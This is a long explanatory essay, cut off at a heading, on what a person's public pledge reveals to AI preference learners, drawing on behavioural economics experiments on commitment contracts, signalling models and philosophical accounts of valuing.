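# What pledges tell a preference learner: held values, claims for an audience, or aspirations

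## Why is it unclear what a pledge says about someone's values?

A pledge is a declared commitment about one's own future conduct. People pledge to give to charity, stop smoking, fly less or call their parents every week, usually in front of others and usually with no penalty for failing. Many do fail, and economists have long puzzled over why people make pledges and then break them. This now matters to engineers too, because much software relies on an estimate of what its user wants. A pledge is difficult to use as evidence for that estimate, since even a sincere pledge can be a poor forecast of what the person will do.

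A preference learner is a system that infers what a person wants from their choices, statements or other behaviour. One well-known technique is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers give a program a reward function, a rule that scores actions, and the program searches for the actions that score best. The inverse technique starts from the actions and searches for a reward function that would explain them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites self-driving cars as a success, where engineers infer a reward function from expert demonstrations and use it to steer vehicles through unfamiliar surroundings. Companies that train chatbots do something similar when they ask people to compare pairs of answers and fit a reward function to their choices. Recommender systems mostly rely on clicks, likes and time spent, although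 *Behavior Latticing* (2026) cites research that found this can leave users significantly worse off.

People don't choose perfectly, so these learners allow for slips. The most common model, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) set out and criticise in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, makes the probability of a choice c proportional to exp(β · E[U(c)]). Here U(c) is how much the person values the outcome, E averages over what might happen, and β measures how reliably she picks what she values. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always takes her favourite option. Because the model treats slips as random noise, it counts whatever a person does repeatedly as what she wants. Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018), in *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!*, give the standard example of a smoker who keeps trying and failing to quit. A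 learner of this kind may wrongly infer that the smoker's true preference is to smoke.

### Revealed, stated and reflective preferences

A revealed preference is one an observer infers from a person's choices. If a man takes the lift to the third floor every morning when he could take the stairs, he reveals a preference for the lift. A stated preference is one a person reports when asked, and this man may well tell his doctor that he would rather take the stairs. A reflective preference is one he would endorse after informed thought. If he knew how the stairs would help his heart and how little time they take, and thought it over calmly, he might decide to climb most days and take the lift when he has shopping.

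Reflective preferences are the hardest to identify because they are hypothetical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) quotes the philosopher Richard Arneson, who describes them as the preferences he would have after thorough deliberation, with all the pertinent information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. The entry adds that there seems to be no easy way to work these out from a person's actual preferences. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) set aside "deep preferences", those that would best satisfy a user's deep values and commitments, because of the same difficulty. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), a language model instead leads users through a dialogue about their values. This approach rests on the theory that reflection often forms preferences that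 did not exist before, which would mean that even a careful interview partly creates the preferences it measures.

The idea of inferring preferences from choices goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice, without reference to mental states. According to the Stanford entry, most economists rejected that definition but still inferred people's preferences from observed choices. When judging policies, they also usually assumed that these preferences match people's true interests.

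Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, show that this assumption can be unreliable. They cite four American companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. When employees had to opt in, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after hire. When the companies enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% were in the plan at that point. A learner that saw only the enrolment records would infer that employees' taste for saving had at least doubled, even though only the default had changed.

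### Pledges, resolutions and contracts

A private resolution has no audience, is easy to make, and has only the person's conscience to enforce it. In *Commitment Contracts*, Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009) cite a study of 3,000 people who made New Year's resolutions in 2007, in which 52% were confident they would succeed and 12% did. They warn that the evidence on resolutions is limited.

A pledge also has an audience. Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to give to effective charities, describes its pledge as a serious commitment made to yourself and displayed publicly, with no legal force. Signers promise to give at least 10% of what they earn until they retire or die, and according to the organisation's *Pledge to give*, only their conscience enforces this. Its *The 10% Pledge* reports more than 11,000 signers. People who break such a pledge may be embarrassed if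 anyone notices, but they lose no money.

A commitment contract is a self-chosen restriction or penalty that makes a later choice harder or less attractive. For example, a saver might open an account on which she forfeits the interest if she misses a monthly deposit. Economists call the wider family commitment devices, and Bryan and colleagues keep the word "contract" for those that involve a second party. They describe commitment devices as ranging from hard, with real money at stake, to soft, where the only penalty for failure is feeling bad. A pledge would fall near the soft end, but many pledges may not qualify at all, because their definition requires that the arrangement have no strategic purpose towards other people. A season ticket to the opera is a commitment device if the buyer wants to become more cultured, but not if she wants to keep her husband away from the football. The ticket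 is the same in both cases, so an observer has to know the motive to classify it, and choice data alone do not contain the motive.

Pledges can be hard to interpret even when money is at stake. Bryan and colleagues imagine a runner, Rachel, who signs a contract just before a ten-mile training run to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks. Suppose she walks at mile six anyway. Her two choices conflict. Perhaps she knew best what was good for her when she signed, and was weak when she walked. Or perhaps she had forgotten how much running hurts when she signed. Her choices alone do not show when she was better informed.

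### Mara's first year

Mara earns $50,000 a year and publicly pledges to give away 10% of it, or $5,000. In the first year she gives $1,500, or 3%, so it is unclear what she wants.

Suppose first that a learner has data only on Mara's giving, and that she gave $125 each month when the pledge called for about $417. The learner considers two possibilities, that she values the larger monthly gift one unit more than the smaller, or the reverse. With β = 1, a gift of $125 is about 2.7 times as likely if she prefers the smaller amount. Over twelve months, that ratio grows to roughly 160,000 to one. The learner would therefore assign a very high probability to Mara wanting to give about 3%, and a budgeting assistant built on it would plan for that. But this calculation treats each month as separate evidence, so the confidence is unjustified if a single cause, such as a rent increase or a habit of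 putting off the transfer, lay behind all twelve gifts.

A learner that has only her words estimates the figure at $5,000. An assistant built on that estimate would see a $3,500 shortfall for the year and try to correct it, perhaps with reminders or an automatic transfer on payday.

A learner that has both Mara's pledge and her conduct needs a rule for combining them. If it gives the pledge a weight w between 0 and 1 and her conduct the rest, its estimate is $1,500 + $3,500w. Equal weights produce $3,250, a sum Mara has neither promised nor given. Her record doesn't determine w, so either whoever builds the system chooses it or training sets it without anyone choosing it.

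One experiment found evidence of this in real models. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 American adults to choose between 13 pairs of lotteries, write instructions for an AI that would choose for them, and then make 13 new choices of their own. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of the new choices from a person's earlier choices, 71% from the written instructions, and 65% with no information about the person. The earlier choices and the instructions pointed to different choices in about a quarter of cases. In those cases, a Claude agent given both followed the instructions 67% of the time, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang connect the difference to how the two companies train their models. For someone in Mara's position, the weight an AI gives her word would then depend partly on which company's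 product she uses.

The small lead for choices over words should not count for much in Mara's case. It arose largely because people struggled to put their attitudes to risk into writing; when Claude wrote the instructions from the same choices, accuracy rose to 73%. Mara's pledge of "10%" is already clear. A larger problem is that Ellis and Huang scored each agent by what people went on to choose. If Mara gives $1,500 again next year, the learner that watched her giving will score higher, but what she values will be no clearer. Ellis and Huang note that people's true preferences may be unclear when they have trouble sticking to plans or say what sounds good.

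### Four ways to read the pledge

*Alignment Revisited* (2025) observes that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable answers. The missing $3,500 means something different depending on which of these the pledge reflects.

On the held-value reading, Mara already values giving a tenth of her income and pledged because she expected to have trouble doing it. The trouble might be present bias, in which people depart from their own plans because they give extra weight to immediate outcomes. She then fell short by her own standards, so the pledge is a better guide to her values than the $1,500, which mostly reflects the trouble she had.

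On the audience reading, Mara's pledge is a claim about who she is that she wants others to believe, or wants to believe herself. Research on questionnaires has long recognised both motives. In their review of this research, Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish impression management, the deliberate attempt to look good to others, from self-deception, the tendency to see oneself too favourably. If either motive explains Mara's pledge, $1,500 may be close to what she wants to give. The pledge is still evidence of how much she values seeing herself as generous, or having her colleagues see her that way.

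On the aspiration reading, Mara does not yet fully hold the value her pledge expresses. She only partly understands why strangers' needs should matter so much to her, and she pledges as a step towards caring about them more. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls such a partly understood reason "proleptic". Neither $5,000 nor $1,500 would then reflect a settled preference. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a similar case, in which a film viewer tries several genres before finding out that he likes thrillers, so his early choices are misleading if taken at face value. But he is discovering a taste he already has, while Mara is still forming her value, partly by pledging.

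The error reading is the default unless another reading explains the evidence better. Perhaps Mara misjudged her budget, skimmed the form, or signed because a colleague was standing at her desk and refusing would have been rude. Her pledge would then be weak evidence of her values, and a learner would do best to ignore it. Her conduct may also reflect an error. If she set up a monthly transfer of the full $417 and her bank card expired in spring, her yearly total could be close to $1,500.

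One pledge can be a mixture of these. Mara may already care about some of the causes she gives to, enjoy her friends' approval, hope to become less attached to money, and have got her sums wrong, all at the same time. The mixture can also change over the year. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that preferences have several layers, that it isn't obvious which layer has authority, and that a system fitted to someone's preferences at one moment may misrepresent their longer-term commitments.

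### How alignment research treats the question

Most research on aligning AI with human values does not draw these distinctions. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers and found that 79% neither defined nor described values. It also found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, while 9% started from principles. About 90% treated values as measurable, and 87% relied on some form of utility maximisation, which means training a system to make a single score as high as possible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had already named this outlook "preferentist" and objected that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values. A score that ranks a gift of $1,500 above one of $5,000 leaves out Mara's reasons. Most AI systems in wide use are also built on the assumption that matching people's preferences matches their values,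 according to a research brief from IEAI (2026), an institute at the Technical University of Munich.

Smart and colleagues started with four highly cited papers, including foundational work on training from human preferences. They gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite those four, and kept 94 that dealt seriously with value alignment. A sample built this way will lean towards preferences, so the 82% describes one dominant tradition better than it describes the whole field, and it leaves out work after 2024. The percentages also depend on the readers' judgement. Readers agreed 86% of the time on whether a paper dealt in preferences or principles, but 75% of the time on whether it defined values at all, which is only modestly better than chance given how lopsided the answers were.

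Smart and colleagues classed 53% of the papers as treating values as static. This is the most troubling finding for pledges, because a learner that assumes values are static cannot represent a pledge as an aspiration, whatever data it receives. It is also the least reliable finding, since their readers agreed with one another on that question only about half the time.

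## When does a pledge report a value the person already holds?

If the signer already held the value when she signed, as the held-value reading supposes, a learner that assumes fixed values can still explain a broken pledge. Philosophers have mostly asked how someone can value a thing and keep acting against it. Economists have asked why such a person would restrict her own later choices, and their experiments have found that many people who restrict their choices don't fit this description.

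### Wanting to want

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known philosophical account in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He called a desire to do something, such as give money away, a first-order desire, and a desire to have a certain desire a second-order desire. If a person also wants that desire to be the one that moves her to act, she has what he called a second-order volition.

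He illustrated the idea with two drug addicts who have the same physical condition and always give in to their cravings. One hates his addiction and tries everything he thinks might help him overcome it. The other never considers whether he wants his craving to move him. A learner that saw only their drug-taking would infer the same preferences for both. To tell them apart, it would need other evidence, such as the first man throwing away his supply or promising his sister he will stop. On the held-value reading, a pledge is an effort of this kind.

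Under Frankfurt's definition, a person can't want her desire to give to be the one that moves her unless she already has some desire to give. So if Mara's pledge expressed a second-order volition, she wanted to give when she signed but acted on other desires during the year. A person who merely wants to have a desire may not have it yet. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better, but who has no wish to take the drug. He might even make sure he couldn't act on the craving if it came. Someone could similarly sign a giving pledge out of curiosity about what generous people feel, and a learner would be wrong to infer that she already wanted to give.

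Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order desire is still only a desire. If Mara's wish to give competes with her wish to spend, a further wish about which should win is one more competing wish, and it isn't obvious why it should settle what she values. Watson instead tied values to a person's judgements about what is good or worth doing. Desires can move her even if she sees nothing good in what she desires. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that this leaves the same difficulty, because one can also ask what gives those judgements their authority.

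Frankfurt had considered a similar regress, in which each desire needs a higher one to endorse it. He thought a person could end it by identifying decisively with one of her desires, which leaves her with no further question about whether to endorse it. Frankfurt meant something that happens in a person's will, so someone can sign a public pledge without it, even though signing can look like that kind of decision. He also allowed that people can be conflicted or deceive themselves about their second-order desires, just as they can about ordinary ones.

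David Lewis proposed in 1989 that to value something is to desire to desire it. His example was another addict, who desires his high but doesn't desire to desire it. He doesn't desire an ordinary sober state of mind but wishes he did, so Lewis concluded that he values sobriety. On this definition, Mara could value giving before she felt any pull towards it, which makes the held-value reading much broader than it is on Frankfurt's. Callard objects to deriving new values from present desires, and anyone who agrees with her would say that Mara, without that pull, is still acquiring the value.

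What data a learner should look for depends on which account it follows, and a list of Mara's donations contains none of it. On Frankfurt's account, her attempts to control herself, such as a standing order she set up and later cancelled, are important. On Watson's, her reasons for thinking a tenth is the right amount matter more. A learner following Lewis would ask her what she wishes she wanted.

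### Why someone who foresees weakness binds herself

Economists usually represent the value of an action as a number and explain broken plans by present bias. Robert Strotz noted in 1955 that someone who foresees a conflict between her plans and her later choices can restrict those choices in advance. In the model David Laibson used in 1997, whatever happens now counts in full, and whatever happens later is multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, in addition to any ordinary discounting. Economists write this factor as β, but we call it s here because β already measures reliability in the noisy-choice model.

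Suppose that going to the gym costs Tom $6 worth of effort on the day and brings him $b worth of better health later, and that s is one half. On Sunday he thinks about going on Monday. The effort and the benefit are both in the future, so he halves both and plans to go if b/2 is greater than 6/2, which means b is above 6. On Monday the effort is immediate and counts in full, while the benefit is still in the future. He now goes only if b/2 is greater than 6, which means b is above 12. If Tom plans to go and then stays at home, b must be between 6 and 12.

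| What the learner observes | What it assumes | What it infers about b |
|---|---|---|
| Tom skips the gym | No present bias (s = 1) | Below 6 |
| Tom skips the gym | Later benefits count half (s = 0.5) | Below 12 |
| Tom plans to go | Any value of s | Above 6 |
| Tom plans to go, then skips | Later benefits count half (s = 0.5) | Between 6 and 12 |

A learner that sees only the skipping and assumes Tom has no bias wrongly concludes that b is below 6. More data won't help, because each further Monday at home makes the learner more confident that Tom doesn't think exercise is worth the effort.

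Adding his plans corrects the lower limit, but the upper limit still depends on s, because skipping shows only that s × b is below 6. Tom might put the benefit at 7 and have a mild bias (s = 0.8), or put it at 20 and have a severe one (s = 0.25). He would plan to go and then skip in both cases, so the learner needs other evidence of how biased he is.

His willingness to bind himself could provide it. Suppose b is 10 and Tom knows he will skip. On Sunday he gives a friend $5, which the friend will return later in the week only if Tom goes. On Monday, going is worth half of $15, or $7.50, which is more than the effort of 6, so he goes and gets his money back. Any deposit above $2 would have been enough. Without present bias, Tom would have gone anyway and gained nothing from the deposit. Economists have therefore often treated demand for commitment contracts as evidence that people want to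 behave differently and know they will have trouble doing so.

People may commit in advance for reasons other than guarding against weak willpower. *Conquering the inner couch potato* (2018) reports an experiment in which participants could commit in advance to a larger reward that required effort or waiting. They often did, but a model in which they were trying to maximise their motivation fitted their choices better than one in which they were guarding against weak willpower. A learner might therefore correctly infer that someone wants the larger reward but mistakenly conclude that she expected to give in.

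### Contracts to exercise more, and to exercise less

In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2019; final version in the *Review of Economic Studies*, 2022), Carrera, Royer and colleagues tested the economists' inference with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Members chose between $80 with no conditions and $80 paid only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer could never pay more, so a member who trusted herself to exercise as much as she wanted had no financial reason to take it. Most members also answered the same question with thresholds of 8 and 16 visits.

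Of the members, 64% took the conditional offer when it required 8 visits, 49% when it required 12 and 32% when it required 16. Members had averaged about seven visits in the previous four weeks, so some were taking a serious risk of getting nothing. In the last wave of the study, the researchers gave a random group the 12-visit contract, and those who had wanted it made 3.5 more visits on average than they otherwise would have. So far the results fit the held-value reading well.

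But Carrera and colleagues also offered the opposite contracts, under which members would receive the $80 only if they stayed below the threshold. Between 27% and 34% accepted, depending on the threshold. Someone might have a good reason to go less, such as a bad knee or an approaching exam, but it is much harder to explain why nearly half of those who took a "more visits" contract also took the "fewer visits" contract at the same threshold. Nobody can sensibly want to commit to both at least 12 visits and at most 11. Accepting one contract was also positively correlated with accepting the other. If the choices had mainly reflected what people wanted from their future selves, the correlation should have been negative.

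Carrera and colleagues checked three innocent explanations for why people took "fewer" contracts. Members who expected to go often rated their chances of meeting a "more" contract higher and a "fewer" contract lower, so they had not misread "fewer" as "more". Carelessness explained little of the demand for "fewer" contracts, since removing participants who failed attention or comprehension checks lowered it only from 31% to 30%. Members who expected to exceed the limit by two or even four visits were nearly as likely to accept, so people weren't just taking contracts they would have met anyway.

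Little depended on each answer, which remains a concern. In the first two waves, the contract questions and most of the other incentive questions together had about a 1% chance of being chosen to count. The researchers told members that smaller amounts were more likely to be drawn, so some may have thought less carefully about the $80 questions. Carrera and colleagues acknowledge that higher stakes might reduce noise.

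### The error reading

The error reading, on which people sign by mistake or out of politeness, fits at least some of these members. Carrera and colleagues suggest that some people misjudge a conditional payment because it is hard to value, some like saying yes to offers or feel pressure to, and others assume that a researcher wouldn't offer them something worthless. Any of these could lead the same person to accept contracts that have opposite aims.

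Errors like these don't cancel out when the answer is yes or no. Suppose that only 5% of people want a contract and that everyone has a 10% chance of choosing wrongly. Then 4.5% accept because they want it and 9.5% accept by mistake, so only about a third of those who accept want the contract. If half of the population wanted it, nine out of ten acceptances would be genuine at the same error rate.

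The same arithmetic applies to pledges. Few people want to give away a tenth of their income, so if Mara's employer gave the form to all its staff, mistakes and politeness could account for a large share of the signatures. If she found the form herself and filled it in at home, politeness would explain very little.

A person can also be wrong about herself, and a learner should treat this differently. Gym members forecast that they would make 11.5 visits over four weeks without any payment, but they made 7.2. Someone who signs up for 12 visits because she overestimates her own discipline has misjudged her future conduct, but she may be right about how much she values exercise. If so, her failure is a reason to distrust her forecasts. Someone who signs up because refusing felt rude reveals much less about how much she values exercise, whether or not she meets the target.

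Both mistakes seem to have been common in the gym. Before some members chose, the researchers showed them a graph of their past visits, asked them to estimate their weekly average, and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. These members became more realistic, and the share willing to take a "more visits" contract fell by 8 percentage points, according to a 2020 draft by Carrera and colleagues.

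This result is surprising if contracts mainly attract people who know their own weakness, because making people more aware of that weakness should have raised demand. Part of the explanation is that contracts are risky for anyone whose circumstances vary. Suppose the effort of a visit is equally likely to be anything between $0 and $1, and the benefit is 80 cents. A contract that forces a member to go every time gives her an average gain of 30 cents. If she is free to choose, and counts later benefits at 80% of their value, she goes whenever the effort is below 64 cents and gains about 31 cents on average. She misses a few worthwhile visits but avoids going on days when the effort exceeds the benefit. A member who knows herself well might therefore value exercise highly and still turn the contract down.

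The contracts weren't all noise, however. Members who had higher attendance goals, or who had gone more often in the past, were more likely to take the "more" contracts and less likely to take the "fewer" ones. Just over half of those who took a "more" contract refused its opposite. But a learner can't simply keep this group and discard the rest, because Carrera and colleagues found that its members showed no stronger desire to change their behaviour, on a separate measure, than anyone else.

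On average, the contracts seem to have harmed the people who took them. Carrera and colleagues estimated losses of $7.91 per person for those who took the 8-visit contract, $18.69 for the 12-visit contract and $10.51 for the 16-visit contract. Many failed and lost the $80; in the group that received the 12-visit contract, 35% of those who had wanted it missed the target. Others put off their visits until the final days, when some visits took more effort than they were worth.

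These estimates come from a model much like Tom's. Carrera and colleagues put the average s at 0.55, close to the one half in the example, and found that members believed it was 0.84. They estimated that members valued the later benefit of a visit at $9.66. The losses also depend on the contested assumption that a person's long-run preferences are the right standard for judging what is good for her. The conclusion that many takers made a mistake therefore already assumes that their plans, not their Monday choices, express what they value.

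### A better measure of wanting to change

If take-up is a poor guide, a learner needs another way to find out whether people want to behave differently. Carrera and colleagues developed one called the behaviour change premium. They asked members how often they would go if they were paid for every visit, at rates from $1 to $12. They also asked for the largest fixed sum members would give up to have the payment.

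Suppose a member expects to go 8 times if she is paid $2 a visit and 9 times if she is paid $3. If she trusts her future self, the increase is worth about $8.50 to her. She collects an extra dollar on each of the 8 visits she would have made anyway, and she is nearly indifferent about the ninth, so it adds only about 50 cents. If she would give up $10 for the increase, she is paying an extra $1.50 for something other than the money. Most likely, she wants to go more often than she expects to and is paying to push herself.

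For a one-dollar increase from rate p, the calculation is:

premium = [W(p + 1) − W(p)] − [V(p) + V(p + 1)] / 2

Here W is the most she would give up for a payment rate and V is the number of visits she expects to make at that rate. The average premium was $1.20 for each extra dollar per visit. Members expected to make about 0.67 more visits for each extra dollar, so they valued an additional visit by their future selves at $1.78. This figure leaves out the step from no payment to $1, where a general liking for offers could have inflated the answers. Including that step raises the figure to $3.00.

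The premium has an advantage over take-up because it can be negative as well as positive. If members overstate what an incentive is worth to them as often as they understate it, their errors cancel in the average. Errors in a yes-or-no choice don't cancel this way, as the 14% example shows. The premium was also close to zero among people who didn't expect the payment to change their behaviour, as it should be if it measures a wish to change.

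Information about their past visits raised the average premium members would pay by $1.36, from $0.66, but lowered demand for the "more visits" contracts. Once members saw how rarely they went, they were willing to pay more to change but less willing to bet $80 that they would. A learner that relied on contract take-up would have inferred that they now cared less about exercise.

The gym experiment therefore offers some support for the held-value reading, though not in the choices economists usually cite. On average, members did want to exercise more than they expected to, and they would pay for it. It is much harder to identify which members did, because a third of the individual premiums were negative, which Carrera and colleagues attribute mostly to error, and a member's premium at one payment rate was only weakly related to her premium at another. So although the method describes a population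 reasonably well, a budgeting assistant couldn't learn much about Mara alone from it.

It also relies on people's forecasts, and some members may have reported the number of visits they hoped to make. Overstated forecasts would tend to lower the premium, so they are unlikely to have produced a positive one. Carrera and colleagues point out that their estimates of s and of the benefit of a visit were almost identical with and without the information about past visits. This would be an odd coincidence if the forecasts had reflected what members hoped to do.

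FORRT's *Who Chooses Commitment?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2024 reproduction that used the study's own materials and confirmed all the main findings, although the atlas labels the overall outcome "mixed". Such a check can't show whether the results would hold at a different gym. Many of these members were students or university staff, and all had already joined a gym. The researchers provided the money at stake, and people are less willing to take such contracts when they must risk their own.

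Evidence from studies of demand for commitment contracts is also divided. Carrera and colleagues list 33 of these studies, and only 17 mention that confusion, social pressure or something similar might explain the demand. Some found that people with stronger present bias were more likely to commit, and others found the reverse. In one study of data-entry workers, the expected link between stronger present bias and commitment appeared only after the workers had used the contracts repeatedly. This suggests that a first signature is less informative than one from someone who knows what she is agreeing to.

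### Commitments that were too weak

The gym members could only accept or refuse a contract that someone else had designed. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) let people design their own. Her experiment had 913 participants from low- and middle-income neighbourhoods in the Philippines. She offered a random group of them a savings account with regular instalments, and those who opened one chose both the savings plan and the penalty for abandoning it. The offer greatly increased bank savings on average, but 55% of the clients defaulted and lost money.

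John's explanation for the defaults is that clients chose penalties too small to overcome their present bias. A learner who overlooks this possibility might take the defaults as evidence that most clients had never much wanted to save. Suppose now that a gym visit takes Tom an effort of 6 and brings him a later benefit of 7. He values later benefits at 0.5 of their full amount but believes he values them at 0.8. He expects to skip the visit, because 0.8 × 7 is 5.6, which is less than 6. With a $1 penalty for skipping, payable later, he expects to go, because 0.8 × 8 is 6.4. On Monday, though, he values the visit and the avoided penalty together at only half of 8, or 4, so he stays at home and pays the dollar. He would have needed a penalty above $5 to go.

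Tom thought the visit was worth it, both before and after he failed. He misjudged how strong his bias was. If he had been completely unaware of it, he wouldn't have bought a contract, and if he had understood it fully, he would have bought a stronger one or none. People who are partly aware of their bias are the most likely to choose a commitment that fails. John's data fit this pattern. Clients who scored higher on her measures of awareness were less likely to open an account and less likely to default, and they chose larger penalties.

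These are correlations, and the clients may have had other motives. Carrera and colleagues note that John also discusses conflict within households. A woman with no self-control problem might open a locked account to keep money away from her husband, much as the season ticket to the opera could be aimed at a spouse. If she later defaulted, perhaps because he found out, we would learn little about her patience or her wish to save.

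Pledges differ from both kinds of contract in ways that could make them better or worse evidence. "I will give 10%" is easier to understand than a conditional payment, so fewer people should misjudge what it means. But people pay nothing when they agree, and an audience adds pressure to say yes. People may also pledge for reasons that neither experiment was designed to measure, including self-signalling, in which they act partly to show themselves what kind of person they are.

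A pledge also has about the weakest penalty of any commitment. If Mara held the value and understood how hard she would find it to act on, she might have arranged an automatic transfer on payday instead. Her reliance on conscience suggests she thought it would be enough. On the held-value reading, then, people who rely on a pledge alone will often underestimate their own bias, and many will give less than they sincerely want to. Some people who refuse to sign will value giving just as much but predict their own behavior more accurately.

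## When is a pledge a claim about identity made for an audience?

Mara signed her pledge in public, which gave her colleagues a reason to think she was generous. On the audience reading, she pledged mainly to convince them or herself of this. Economists call this signalling. Their models suggest that an audience can make a pledge excellent evidence of the signer's values or no evidence at all, depending partly on how much the signer cares what the audience thinks.

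### Signalling to other people

The economist Michael Spence set out the basic idea in 1973, using education as his example. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but if able people find studying easier, a degree can be a sign of ability even when the courses taught nothing useful for the job. If everyone found a degree equally hard to get, employers couldn't infer anything about ability from it.

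A giving pledge can work the same way. Suppose 80% of the people in Mara's office are committed to giving. Pledging lowers a committed person's utility by 2 and an uncommitted person's by 5. The loss comes from the money she will feel obliged to give and the embarrassment if she falls short, and it is smaller for a committed person because she minds parting with the money less. Colleagues can't see who is committed, and they assume that anyone who doesn't pledge is uncommitted. If colleagues are sure someone is committed, her reputation is worth R to her, and if they think there is only an 80% chance, it is worth 80% of R.

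If R is 4, a committed person gains 4 from pledging and loses 2, so she signs. An uncommitted person would gain at most 4 and lose 5, so she doesn't. A learner can therefore be certain that everyone who signs is committed.

This arrangement is unstable if R is 7. As long as only committed people sign, an uncommitted person can gain a reputation worth 7 by giving up 5, so she signs too. Once everyone has signed, colleagues can infer only that a signer has an 80% chance of being committed. That reputation is worth 5.6, still more than 5, so nobody drops out. A learner that began with the 80% figure therefore learns nothing from a signature about whether the signer is committed.

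| Value of a firm reputation (R) | Who pledges | Chance that a signer is committed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | No signers |
| 4 | Committed people only | 100% |
| 5.5 | Committed people and 40% of the uncommitted | 91% |
| 7 | Everyone | 80% |

The third row is a balance between the other cases. When 40% of uncommitted people sign, a signer's reputation is worth exactly 5 to them, so neither those who sign nor those who don't have a reason to switch.

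A pledge can therefore be less informative the more its signers care about the audience. Some interest in reputation is necessary here, since at R = 1 even committed people don't pledge. Beyond a certain point, though, more interest only adds signers who don't hold the value.

The result also depends on how colleagues interpret silence. Suppose pledging is unusual in the office and nobody thinks worse of a person for not doing it. Someone who stays silent then keeps the 80% reputation, worth 5.6 when R is 7. Signing could add at most 1.4, which is less than the 2 a committed person loses by signing, so nobody signs. Everyone could sign in one office and nobody in another, even if both had the same people and the same concern for reputation, and a learner would find out nothing about individuals from either list. The learner would need to know what is customary in Mara's office to interpret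 her signature.

Penalties affect the result too. If uncommitted people expect to break the pledge without anyone noticing, they might lose only 3 by signing instead of 5. Everyone would then sign even at R = 4, because an 80% reputation is worth 3.2. This is a serious problem for ordinary pledges, since few people check whether they are kept.

The 80% figure is high for a promise to give away a tenth of one's income. If only 20% of the office were committed and R were 7, about 10% of the uncommitted would sign, and a signer would have a 71% chance of being committed. No more of the uncommitted would sign, because each extra false signature makes the pledge less impressive and so less worth having. Mistakes like those in the gym have no such limit, because a careless person doesn't stop signing when the signature loses its prestige. A rare value is therefore easier to detect among calculating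 people than among careless ones.

Ali and Bénabou (2020), in *Image versus Information*, study the same problem for a whole society. In their model, people contribute to a public good partly because they care about it and partly to look good. An authority decides how visible contributions will be, observes the total, and then chooses a policy such as a subsidy or a law. Visibility increases contributions but makes it harder for the authority to learn what people value, because a high total might only mean that they have come to care more about their image. Ali and Bénabou conclude that a society whose preferences are changing quickly should generally have more privacy, since the authority has more to learn. Similarly, a company that displays its users' pledges may get them to give more but learn less from the pledges about what they want.

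### Signalling to oneself

People also seem to choose actions for what those actions will show them about themselves. In a 1984 experiment, the psychologists George Quattrone and Amos Tversky asked people to hold an arm in very cold water, both before and after exercise. In between, they told some participants that people with healthy hearts could bear the cold longer after exercise, and told others the reverse. Participants' endurance tended to shift in the direction they had been told meant a healthy heart. The shift could only be a sign of a healthy heart, not a cause of one, and most participants denied having tried to change their times.

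This is self-signalling. *Identity, Morals, and Taboos* (2011), by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, gives a general model of it. In the model, a person has a value, such as concern for strangers, that may be strong or weak. She has a fairly good sense of how strong it is when she acts, but she may later forget. She will remember that she gave money to a shelter, but she may no longer know whether she felt compassion or simply wanted the collector to go away. She then has to judge her values from her record, much as a stranger would.

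She also cares what the judgement will be, and Bénabou and Tirole allow for two reasons. She may enjoy thinking of herself as a good person, and the belief may also be useful, because it is easier to resist temptation when she believes that a goal is important to her. Since she can foresee this, she has a motive to act now in ways that will later count as evidence in her favour. Bénabou and Tirole treat such acts as investments in identity.

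In a simplified version, she makes the investment if

D + m × K × (p₁ − p₀) > c

Here c is the cost of the act and D is her direct gain from it. K is how much she would value being certain that she is committed, and m is the chance that she will have to rely on her record. Her later belief that she is committed is p₁ if she remembers acting and p₀ if she remembers not acting.

The office example also applies when Mara's audience is her future self, with m × K in place of R. Suppose D is zero and K, the value she places on being certain of her own generosity, is 10. If m, the chance that she will forget her motives, is 40%, the pledge is worth up to 4. She signs only if she is committed, so her later self can rely on the signature. If m is 70%, the pledge is worth up to 7, and she signs whether or not she is committed. Years later she remembers signing but realises that she would have signed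 whatever her values were, so she is still only 80% sure of them.

She gains little by signing in the second case. If nobody had offered her a pledge, she would have been 80% sure that she was committed, without the trouble of signing. Once she was offered one, she had to sign to avoid concluding that she was uncommitted. Bénabou and Tirole describe a similar treadmill, in which people who have already invested heavily in an identity keep investing in it and can end up worse off.

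Their model also explains why one good deed sometimes leads to another and sometimes becomes an excuse to stop. Someone who is unsure whether she is generous gains much more from further evidence than someone who is already confident. A person who often acts generously or makes pledges might therefore doubt herself more, and hold weaker values, than someone who does so less often.

The model assumes that people interpret their own records shrewdly, and many probably don't. Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec, who proposed an earlier model of self-signalling, distinguished people who allow for their wish to look good to themselves when they interpret their own actions from people who take those actions at face value. If Mara takes her pledge at face value, she will come to believe she is committed simply because she signed it.

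In either case, a learner can't easily find out by asking her. Mara may answer that she took the pledge because she cares deeply about global poverty. But if she has lost track of her motives, she may have inferred that she cares from the fact that she pledged, and the learner would then be counting the pledge twice.

### When other people notice an intention

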